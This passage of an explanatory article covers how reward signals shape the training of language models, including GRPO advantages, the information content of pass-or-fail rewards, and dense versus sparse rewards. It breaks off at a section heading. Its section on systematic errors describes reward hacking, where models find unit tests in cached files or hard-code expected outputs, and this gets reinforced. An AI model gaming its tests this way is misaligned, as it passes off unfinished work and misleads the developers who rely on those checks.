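# Training signal quality and what it lets AI models learn

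## What a training signal is and what makes it clean

A training signal is the information that determines how training changes a machine-learning model. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, changes its weights, which are usually billions of numbers. Given some text, the weights determine a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the model writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to make some continuations more likely and others less likely, and the signal determines which ones and by how much.

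A model can learn a skill in training only if the signal favours that skill over its alternatives. A signal may fail to do this because it arrives rarely, contains mistakes, or measures something other than what the developers wanted. These failures have mattered more in practice since late 2024, when developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a person, a program or another model scores them. How much a model can learn this way depends at least partly on the quality of the scores.

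### Four training methods

Developers train current models in stages, each with its own signal. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released models, documents one such sequence. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the reasoning version went through pre-training and two shorter stages that prepared the base model, then learned from worked examples, then preferences, and finally automatic checks.

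Pre-training uses ordinary text. At every position in a passage, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. Each token therefore provides a training signal. Olmo 3's main pre-training stage used 5.93 trillion tokens, compared with 45 billion in all training after the base model, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

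Supervised fine-tuning applies the same next-token rule to demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. The feedback is just as frequent, but somebody has to supply the responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its first widely known reasoning model, argues for looking beyond human demonstrations because a model that copies them cannot be expected to find better solutions than they contain.

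Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs no demonstrations. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The model being trained then writes responses, the reward model gives each a single number, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preferred and rejected responses, a method called direct preference optimization (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Human and machine judges both have biases that affect the scores. DeepSeek used one of its own models instead of people to compare responses for helpfulness, and had it judge each pair four times with the responses in shuffled order, because the order can affect the judgment. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses in its 66,000 pairs to similar lengths, so that the reward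 model would not simply learn to give longer responses higher scores.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, the verifier. For a mathematics problem, the verifier compares the final answer with an answer key, and for a programming problem, it runs the code. Nathan Lambert, who helped coin the term, recalls in his online textbook that his team first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, he explains that "verifiable" fits better because a programming task may have countless correct solutions, and a program can check any of them. The verifier gives one reward for each complete output, however long. In DeepSeek's training, an output could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to twice that.

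### One update on a coding task

Lambert gives a programming task small enough to follow through a whole update. The prompt is to write a Python function, fib(n), that computes the nth Fibonacci number, where fib(0) is 0 and fib(1) is 1. Three short checks, called unit tests, run the function and verify that fib(0) returns 0, fib(1) returns 1 and fib(10) returns 55. An attempt that passes all three earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0.

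Suppose that the model writes eight attempts and three of them pass. Its pass rate on the task, the share of attempts that succeed, is then 3/8. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that many developers of reasoning models have since adopted, turns the eight rewards into eight advantages, which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than its group:

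advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean here is 0.375. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which here is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each failing attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. The three positive advantages and the five negative ones sum to exactly zero.

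GRPO then assigns an attempt's advantage to every token in it. Training makes every token in the three passing attempts more likely and every token in the five failing attempts less likely, including the correct lines of a function with a single mistake. The algorithm also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion from its value when the model wrote the attempts, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the training objective. A separate penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy of itself.

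The group mean measures how hard the task is for the model. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, it would have received an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so a rare success changes the weights more than a routine one. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This wastes a lot of computation, because generating the attempts takes most of the time and energy in RLVR, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports for Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers screened the prompts beforehand and dropped those the model already solved too often.

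DeepSeek used this procedure to train R1-Zero without any demonstrations, using 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following the required format. Over 10,400 steps, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### The claim that a clean signal is enough

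Results of this kind started a dispute about what the training had done. Researchers at Tsinghua University had found that a base model, meaning the model before reward training, could answer as many questions as its trained successor if it had enough tries. In May 2025, Patel discussed this sceptical view with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, an episode of his technology podcast. He asked whether reinforcement learning might only bring out abilities the base model already has.

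Douglas, who worked on scaling up reinforcement learning, disagreed. He doubted that the Tsinghua experiments had used enough computing power to show much. Reinforcement learning had given the programs that taught themselves Go and chess knowledge beyond any human player's, he said, "provided the RL signal is sufficiently clean". He saw nothing in the algorithm's structure to stop it from doing the same for a language model, given enough computing power and the right method.

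His examples of clean signals were the correct answer to a mathematics problem and a passing set of unit tests. He thought human preferences were a poor guide to which answer is better, partly because people favour longer ones, and said a user's thumbs-up can be "a pretty terrible reward signal". He conceded that models game unit tests too, but said that the tests "aren't perfect, but they're much closer". If a model can work out what a test checks, for instance by finding the test among the cached files on the machine, it may write the expected values straight into its code.

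Douglas's claim depends on what counts as a "clean" signal. If "clean" means only "good enough to teach the skill", then every failure of reinforcement learning shows that the signal was dirty, and no experiment could disprove the claim. Testing it requires identifying a signal's strengths and flaws before training starts. This takes more than one scale, because a signal can be excellent in one respect and bad in another.

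### Density, random error, systematic error and ambiguity

Density is how much feedback a model receives relative to how much it writes. The Fibonacci task has a sparse reward because the model receives only a single verdict at the end. An attempt with a flawless recursion and a wrong base case earns the same 0 as an attempt that does not run at all, and the reward does not show which line to change. In the same interview, Bricken contrasted this with pre-training, where the model gets some credit at every token, even when it gave the right one a probability of only 1%. Developers can make the coding reward somewhat denser by granting partial credit, such as two thirds for passing two of three tests. Density is separate from accuracy, so a sparse reward can still be entirely correct.

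A wrong verdict can go either way. A false positive is an incorrect attempt that earns the reward, and a false negative is a correct attempt that does not. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, call such errors random when they depend on nothing except whether the attempt is correct. Programmers know a common source of them, the flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the very same code. Suppose that the machine running the Fibonacci tests crashes now and then and records a failure, and that this happens to one of the three correct attempts. Only two attempts now earn a reward. The unlucky one gets an advantage of −0.58 where it should have had +1.29, and the update pushes the model away from a good solution. Next time, though, the crash will hit some other solution. No way of writing the function gains from it, and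 over many updates the average push still favours correct code, only more weakly. (How much more weakly depends on a quantity called Youden's index, which combines the rates of false positives and false negatives.)

Some flaky tests fail in a pattern rather than at random. If a test fails because of a tight time limit on a busy machine, it will fail slow solutions more often than fast ones.

An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the task or the attempt. Douglas himself raised the example that matters most for his claim. A function that returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and nonsense for every other number, passes all three Fibonacci tests. If one such attempt is added to the three honest successes, four of the eight attempts earn a reward, and each of the four, including the fake, gets an advantage of +1.00. The update makes hard-coding more likely, so the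 next group contains more of it. Unlike the crash, hard-coding passes the tests every time. Gupta and Joshi call such an error exploitable if the model can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it, and they observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

DeepSeek designed R1's training to limit this danger. It used no reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large training runs, and it used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. Systematic errors can also deny reward to correct answers, and then there may be nothing to exploit. For example, a checker that compares answers character by character may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", even if the mathematics is correct.

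Ambiguity is a fault in the request. If Lambert's prompt left out the clause "where fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1", a model could reasonably start the Fibonacci sequence with two ones, as many people do. Its function would return 1 for fib(0) and 89 for fib(10), and it would fail even though the tests ran properly and compared the right numbers. Gupta and Joshi separate such specification errors from verifier errors because a better judge fixes only the latter. They also point out that someone has to choose what to reward. A right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning, but not if the aim is only the right answer.

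Adding one clause to the specification of a Fibonacci function settles what counts as a correct answer, but nobody knows what clause would do the same for an essay. Douglas thought AI was more likely to become capable of winning a Nobel Prize than a Pulitzer Prize for a novel, because scientific work has more layers that someone can verify.

### What a skill costs, and whether it can be reached

The dispute over clean signals involves two questions that are easy to confuse: how much training a model needs to learn a skill, and whether more training of the same kind would ever produce that skill.

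Douglas distinguished what models can learn from how fast they learn. He said that a model could currently be taught anything given a clean enough signal, but that there was no evidence that models learn as fast as people do. The podcast's published transcript garbles this remark, but its sense is preserved in Metacast's *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, a machine transcript of the same episode. Douglas also said that developers could spend money on computing power and let the model stumble on success by itself, or spend it on people who can give finer feedback.

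Several well-known doubts about reinforcement learning are about its efficiency. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the method yields "a relatively small amount of learning" for the computation it uses. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) observed that companies were building separate practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or to build financial models in Excel, and argued that nobody would need to do this if models were close to learning the way people do. Both could be right even if a good enough signal can teach any skill.

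A model's average score can rise because it has gained a new ability or because it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 1, this is the average pass rate. As k grows, it includes more of the tasks that the model solves only rarely. A model with a 1% pass rate on a problem has about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts, and about a 92% chance in 256. If a base model catches up with its trained successor at large k, as in the Tsinghua result that Patel cited, the training may have made success more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems.

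In practice, the two questions are hard to separate because every training run is limited in length. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can exploit may stop or reverse it. But they add that random errors also lower the final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed. Sparse rewards show the same problem more clearly. Suppose a model succeeds once in a million attempts on a set of tasks, and the verifier never errs. At 512 attempts per step, the rate in DeepSeek's run, the model would first succeed after roughly 2,000 steps and would succeed about five times in the whole run of 10,400 steps.

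## How much a single success-or-failure reward can teach

Several researchers have concluded that reward training must be an inefficient way to teach, because RLVR usually gives a single verdict on a whole attempt. They argue that a verdict of success or failure contains at most one bit of information, and that a model cannot learn more from an attempt than the feedback contains. New skills take many bits, so by this argument reward training can teach them only through an enormous number of attempts.

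It is mathematically certain that a single success-or-failure reward carries at most one bit of information. Where a model's learning comes from and how many bits a skill takes are empirical questions, and the answers depend heavily on what the model already knows.

### Bits per attempt

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is much more likely than the other, the reply is less of a surprise on average and contains less information. For a task with pass rate p, the average information in a verdict is the binary entropy:

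H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A success-or-failure verdict provides an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, but only about 0.011 bits at 0.1%. At the lower rate, a success provides about 10 bits, but there are 999 failures for each success, and each failure provides only 0.0014 bits. The formula is symmetric, so the average is just as low for a model that passes 99.9% of the time.

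Low pass rates are an even bigger problem in GRPO, because a group in which every attempt fails produces no update. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a group of eight has about a 0.8% chance (1 − 0.999⁸) of containing a success, so the model has to write roughly 1,000 attempts to get one group with a success. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 10 million tokens.

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Groups of eight with both successes and failures | Attempts per usable group | Tokens per usable group |
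|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99% | 8 | 80,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% | 14 | 140,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 7.7% | 104 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.8% | 1,000 | 10 million |

A demonstration is more informative than a success-or-failure reward because it shows the right answer, while the reward shows only whether the model's own answer was right. If a question has four equally likely answers, seeing the correct one provides 2 bits of information, and learning whether a guess was correct provides 0.81 bits. With two possible answers there is no difference, since a wrong guess reveals the right one. With 100,000 equally likely answers, about the number of tokens in a large model's vocabulary, the demonstration provides 16.6 bits and the reward 0.00018 bits.

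John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, derived a limit for the training update itself in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which appeared in September 2025. His analysis covers policy-gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs. In the basic version, the update from one attempt is the product of two parts. One is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that attempt more likely. The other is the advantage. The direction depends only on the model and on what it wrote, so it would be the same whatever the verifier rewarded. Anything the update reveals about the reward must come through the advantage:

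I(update; reward function | history) ≤ H(advantage) ≤ log₂ B

The left side is the information that the update contains about the unknown reward function, given the training so far, and B is the number of values the advantage can take. The bound does not depend on the model's size. If the initial model never earns a reward, the advantage never varies, so its entropy is zero and the model learns nothing. Schulman notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning may not be subject to this limit. For example, an algorithm that also trained the model to predict its surroundings could extract more information from each attempt.

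As the Fibonacci task showed, a single verdict also cannot locate a mistake. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on giving models verbal feedback about each step, attributes this to the same one-bit limit. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, described the same problem to Patel in October 2025, saying that reinforcement learning amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". In his example, three of a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem reach the right answer, and training reinforces even the wrong turns those three took. He called the method terrible but thought the imitation of people that preceded it was much worse, and he credited reinforcement learning with finding solutions that people might not have thought of.

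Karpathy's complaint is partly about noise, which more attempts can average out. If a wrong step appears in failures as often as in successes, training raises and lowers its probability by roughly equal amounts over a long run. Averaging does not change the limit on how many bits each attempt can provide.

### Ord's estimate

How much a model can learn from a given amount of computation depends on both the number of attempts and the information in each:

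bits per unit of computation = attempts per unit of computation × bits per attempt

The entropy formula covers only the second factor. The first factor shrinks as attempts get longer, and developers have been training models on longer and longer tasks.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information a token can provide in pre-training and in reward training. Early in pre-training, a token can provide up to 16 bits, roughly enough to pick out one entry in the vocabulary. Ord put the figure at about 3 bits for most of pre-training, because by then the model can predict most of the text. For reward training, he took 10,000 tokens as a plausible length for an attempt by an early reasoning model, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks he guessed a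 million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concluded that the move to reward training had cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. This range is rough, since dividing 3 bits by his two figures for reward training gives 30,000 and 3 million.

These figures also assume that the model succeeds about half the time. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a 10,000-token attempt yields about a millionth of a bit per token, roughly the maximum for Ord's million-token attempts.

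Ord checked his figure for pre-training against the size of GPT-4, which he assumed had about a trillion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. At 30 bits per weight, GPT-4 could store 3 bits per token. But a network can learn less than its size in computer storage suggests. Schulman cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and at that rate GPT-4 could have retained only 0.2 bits per token. Ord's gap would then be smaller but would remain, since 0.2 is still 2,000 times 0.0001.

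Ord cautioned that his numbers are upper limits, so a method with a higher limit need not teach more. He also noted that much of the information in pre-training data is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while whether the model succeeded at its task is nearly always worth knowing.

A developer can also raise the ceiling by grading attempts more finely. With partial credit for its three tests, the Fibonacci task has four possible scores, which can contain up to 2 bits. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory contain 32. Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score, even with a good way to measure partial success. The limit of one bit thus applies to pass-or-fail rewards and not to reward training in general, but going from one bit to a few does little against a factor of thousands. (Feedback on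 intermediate steps and practice on easier tasks are other ways to get more from each attempt.)

### Learning without information from the reward

Entropy measures how unpredictable a reward is, but an unpredictable reward may still be useless. If a fair coin toss decides whether an attempt earns a 1 or a 0, each reward has a full bit of entropy but contains no information about which answers are right, so a model that could learn only from the information in its rewards would learn nothing useful.

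*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. Its developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout its training. The researchers trained each checkpoint for 500 steps with reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems, using either correct or random rewards. They generated new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

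Early in OLMo-2's pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pre-training, accuracy started at 2.5%, and correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 percentage points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3 points. The next stage of training used a more selective mix of text with more material aimed at particular tasks. At a checkpoint shortly after that stage began, accuracy was 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs ended with accuracy between 59% and 77.5%.

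These gains must have come from something other than the reward. Mao and colleagues found two candidates, the prompt and the model itself. In one experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never went above 23%. In another experiment, they trained two checkpoints on the same attempts with the same random rewards, and the later checkpoint gained more on average.

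The answer to an arithmetic problem follows from the question, so strictly speaking the prompt contains all the information the model needs. The model still lacks a reliable way to compute the answer. Training can improve that without adding information about which answers are correct, if the model can already do much of the computation. Mao and colleagues don't know how random updates achieve this. They allow that the model may only be learning to write out its answers in a way that makes correct ones more frequent.

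Random rewards are not a practical substitute for correct ones. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. The best runs also make the method look better than it is, because identifying them requires the correct answers. Choosing one run out of 32 this way can itself supply up to 5 bits of information.

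AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned without human games, and both the rules and its learning algorithm are simple to describe. On the standard mathematical definition of information, computation cannot add any to what those descriptions contain, so it is unclear where the information in AlphaZero's weights came from. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) addresses this puzzle by proposing a different measure for learners with limited computing power. Under this measure, simulating a simple process can create structure that such a learner can use.

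This undercuts the idea that a model can learn only what somebody put into its training, and it supports Douglas's appeal to game-playing programs. But AlphaZero is weaker evidence about how much a single success-or-failure reward can teach. It learned not only from the result of each game but also by imitating, at every move, the choices of its own search through possible continuations. Those choices provide far more information than a win or a loss.

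### How many bits a skill takes

A low rate of bits per attempt may not matter if some useful skills take very few bits to learn. Researchers can test this indirectly by letting training change only part of the model and measuring how much of the improvement remains, since nobody can read a skill's information content directly from the weights.

The usual way to train only a small number of parameters is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to each large weight matrix. The rank sets the size of the small matrices, and the minimum is 1. Schulman predicted from his bound that rank 1 would be enough for training on rewards. In one of his experiments, an 8-billion-weight Llama model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. Rank-1 LoRA,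 with about 3 million trainable numbers, reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. By the same count, the rewards in DeepSeek's whole R1-Zero run contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes TinyLoRA, a method that projects a handful of trainable numbers through fixed random matrices and shares those numbers across many parts of the model. The team trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With 13 trainable numbers, GRPO raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

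Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each take up 208 bits, so whatever the model learned in that run, beyond what was already in its frozen weights, fits in that space. The run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the rewards could have contained up to 90,000 bits, hundreds of times more than the model could keep.

Part of the gain may be superficial. For the same model on the same test, Morris and colleagues also list an untrained score of 88.2%, from an earlier study with a different set-up. Such a large gap between two untrained scores suggests that the prompt and the required answer format matter a good deal, and a model can probably learn a format in very few bits. Their results on harder material are more persuasive. Averaged over six mathematics tests, training just 13 numbers raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement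 from training all 7.6 billion weights, which raised it to 55.2%.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for these problems was already in the model, and that training changed only its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trainable numbers to approach their full improvement. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training. All the experiments used mathematics, so the results may not carry over to other subjects.

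There is also evidence that training too few weights limits how much a model learns from this reward. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a dozen ways of training a small part of a model, starting from small models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, full training raised the average score from 40.5% to 44.9%, while VeRA, which trains only a few scaling factors, raised it to 40.7%. Rank-1 adapters also fell short.

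This conflicts with Schulman's result, perhaps partly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Schulman found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full training, and he searched for a good rate for each size of update, as did Morris and colleagues. Yin and colleagues used the same rate for every method in their main comparison. Their starting models had also already learned much of what reward training usually teaches first. The number of bits a skill takes depends on the starting model, so the remaining gains may have required larger changes.

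Studies of ordinary training runs, in which every weight can change, find that the changes are unusually concentrated. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that RLVR changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning does, regardless of the algorithm. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) attributes this pattern to the pre-trained model, which causes the visible changes to fall in mostly the same small set of weights across different algorithms. Both findings are weak evidence about how much information the model gains from the reward. The count in *Sparsity Curse* uses a 16-bit number format that rounds away very small changes, and even a tenth of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model is 700 million numbers.

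*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that keeping only the most important direction of change in each weight matrix preserves most of the improvement on a mathematics test. Its method extrapolates along these directions from the early part of a run. With as little as 15% of the usual training, it matched and often beat full RLVR on mathematics tests with three models. If the later updates can be predicted from the early ones, most of the later rewards repeat information the model has already received.

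### Fewer bits about the right thing

The experiments with tiny updates suggest a reply to the argument from bits. A reward provides very little information compared with pre-training, but all of it concerns whether the model succeeded. Most of what pre-training provides concerns the next word in texts unrelated to the task.

Morris and colleagues use a version of this argument to explain why GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning with so few trainable parameters. A demonstration does not mark which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the useful steps together with the author's phrasing. With rewards, features that lead to success correlate with high scores and irrelevant ones do not, and repeated sampling makes the difference clearer. They acknowledge that the demonstrations in their comparison came from a dataset rather than the model itself, and that supervised fine-tuning might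 do better on the model's own solutions.

A broader and more speculative version of the reply is that this difference in relevance explains why reward training works in general. It draws on two impressions from practice. First, large gains often appear within tens of steps, which never happens in pre-training. At the 512 attempts per step that DeepSeek used, ten steps supply at most 5,120 bits, so those bits must have a large effect. Second, fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts tends to work less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning gives feedback on every token.

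The poorer results of fine-tuning on the model's own successes don't show that denser information is worse. The model wrote those attempts itself, so their tokens contain nothing new to it. The only new information is which attempts the verifier accepted, the same bit per attempt that reinforcement learning uses. For fresh attempts with rewards of 1 and 0, the simplest policy-gradient update is the same as fine-tuning on the successes. In practice the methods differ because fine-tuning on successes ignores the failures and often reuses attempts from an earlier version of the model. Either difference may explain the poorer results.

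The speed of the gains is harder to explain away, but it fits the narrower conclusion that reward training is efficient when the base model is already strong enough to need only a small change to do the task. Even the speculative reply does not remove the shortage of information for tasks that require larger changes. A model could not learn a language from scratch through pass-or-fail rewards, because it would need an enormous amount of information and would almost never succeed at the start.

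This is one reason developers often add a stage between pre-training and reward training that uses text resembling the target tasks. The model can learn from every token in that text, and by the time reward training starts, it succeeds often enough to learn from success-or-failure rewards. The pass rate does not fully measure how ready a model is for reward training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of their arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

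Ord offered another explanation of how reward training could succeed with so little information. He suspected that it improves a narrower range of skills than pre-training does. DeepMind had found that training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and a program that beat everyone at Go could not play noughts and crosses. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that developers did not plan for, so a model that improved on one test usually improved on others too. Ord expected reward training to produce fewer of these unplanned abilities and to bring progress mainly on the tasks that companies chose to reward. Testing this would require measuring skills that the training did not reward, but the experiments with tiny updates measured only mathematics.

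## What richer feedback adds when success is rare

Some tasks are so hard for a model that none of its attempts succeeds. A pass-or-fail reward then teaches it nothing, however accurate the verifier is. Researchers have tried giving feedback that separates better failures from worse ones, and giving help that makes a first success more likely. Each method has trained models to succeed almost every time on some tasks where ordinary reward training made no progress. Both methods need something beyond an answer key, and both have failed on other tasks.

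### When every attempt fails

GRPO cannot make progress on a problem until an attempt succeeds, because every advantage is zero in a group that fails completely. Many ordinary training problems are out of reach for small models. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion weights, 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics set. It solved fewer than half of the problems even once. Many training programs discard problems the model never solves to save computation.

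A model can fail a problem many times in a row and still be able to solve it. With a 1% pass rate, it would fail 128 times in a row about 28% of the time. Qu and colleagues collected 256 problems for which the model had failed all 128 attempts at each, and when they tested it on them again, its pass rate was 0.6%. Reward training on these problems alone raised the pass rate to 13.6%, so a few lucky successes were enough to start the learning.

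Adding easier problems made this much less likely. With 256 problems that the model already solved about 30% of the time, the final pass rate on the hard set was 8.2% instead of 13.6%. With about 1,000 easy problems, it was 2.2%. The team's favoured explanation is ray interference, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning. All problems share the same weights, and successes on the easy ones dominate the updates, making the model more certain of the approaches that work on them. Its attempts at the hard problems become less varied, so a first success there becomes rarer.

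An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, shows the effect within a typical run. The share of problems the model failed in all 16 attempts fell at first and then rose again. After about 150 steps, the model was failing some problems it could solve before training. The average reward still kept improving, because the share of problems the model solved every time kept growing.

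Part of the damage could be dilution, since adding easy problems leaves a smaller share of the attempts for each hard one. To study interference more closely, Qu and colleagues trained on one hard problem and one easy one. Learning on the hard problem sped up slightly when the easy one was on a related subject. An equally easy but unrelated problem slowed it badly, even though it took up no more of the attempts.

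The team also tried to get more first successes by making the model's attempts more varied. They added a reward for randomness, loosened the limits on each update, and rewarded the model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts. None of these changes made many more hard problems solvable, and the first two made the model's output increasingly random.

### Which step earned the reward

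If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. When one attempt goes wrong at step 7 and another in its group succeeds, GRPO makes the failed attempt's six correct steps less likely along with the error.

Working out which steps deserve the credit or the blame for a result is the credit assignment problem. One solution is to measure how much each step changes the chance of success:

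step advantage = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

After six correct steps, the model in this example has four left, so its chance of success is 1/16. A correct seventh step raises the chance to 1/8, for an advantage of +1/16. An error lowers it to 0, for an advantage of −1/16, but doesn't reduce the credit assigned to the six earlier steps.

The training program can only estimate these chances. The VinePPO method does this by having the model finish the solution several times from each intermediate point and counting how often it succeeds. This works only if some continuations succeed. After one correct step in the example, the chance of success is still 1 in 512, so a handful of continuations would almost always give an estimate of zero.

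*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested several training methods on a task where the model initially never succeeded. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct received a list of the connections in a star-shaped network with ten branches, each ten nodes long, and had to write out the path from the centre to a given tip. Pass-or-fail training left its success rate at zero. So did three other methods: VinePPO, which gives step-level feedback; a similar step-level method that measures progress with a second model; and a method that rewards at least one success among several attempts. The two step-level methods ran about five times as long as the others.

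All four methods worked on a smaller network, with three branches of three nodes, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time. VinePPO needed fewer training steps there than the pass-or-fail reward did. On the large network, no continuation ever succeeded, so every estimated chance of success was zero, as was every difference between those estimates. Better credit assignment can speed up learning that has already begun, but it cannot start learning if it relies on estimates from the model's own successes.

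### Partial credit and step-level grades

A grader that can recognise progress can give useful feedback even when no attempt succeeds. If it counted the correct steps before the first error in the ten-step example, a group of eight attempts would contain at least two different scores more than 99% of the time. Training would first make the early steps more reliable, and the model would then reach the later ones more often.

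Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared the two kinds of reward on a deliberately simple task, writing one particular film quotation about a box of chocolates. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B produced it 0.48% of the time. The sparse reward paid only for the complete quotation. The dense reward counted the single-character changes needed to turn the output into the quotation and paid more when there were fewer of them:

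reward = 1 − changes needed / length of the longer text

After training with the dense reward, the model produced the exact quotation 48.8% of the time. The sparse reward left it at 10.0%, which the paper treats as a failure.

The advantage of the dense reward depended on the model's initial success rate. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and reached 99.9% with the sparse reward alone. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, and neither reward changed that.

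The team repeated the comparison on one problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of integers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). Setting the first factor to zero gives 67 pairs and setting the second to zero gives 51. Both sets include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. For the dense reward, a language model with 32 billion weights checked each solution for five milestones, from setting up the algebra to removing the duplicate pair. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, increasing so that the model being trained would not learn to reach only the easy ones. The correct answer was worth 1.

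Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with the sparse reward and 92.2% after training with the dense one. It was trained and tested on the same problem, so the result does not show that it improved at any others. To design the dense reward, people had to solve the problem, divide the solution into milestones and anticipate how the model might collect points without finishing. They deducted 0.3 for going round in circles and 0.5 for leaving out a final answer. Writing such a scheme for thousands of problems would take a lot of expert work, and a grading model can misjudge steps or reward the wrong ones.

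Partial credit can also leave a model just short of the goal. Clay and colleagues ran the same AIME training on a copy of the model that they had first trained to avoid the correct solution. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer. The scheme gave a reward of exactly 0.6 for the answer 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, and for reaching all five milestones with some other wrong answer. The quotation task had a similar weakness, because an output with one wrong letter in the 68-character quotation already scored more than 0.98.

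### From partial credit to a strict test

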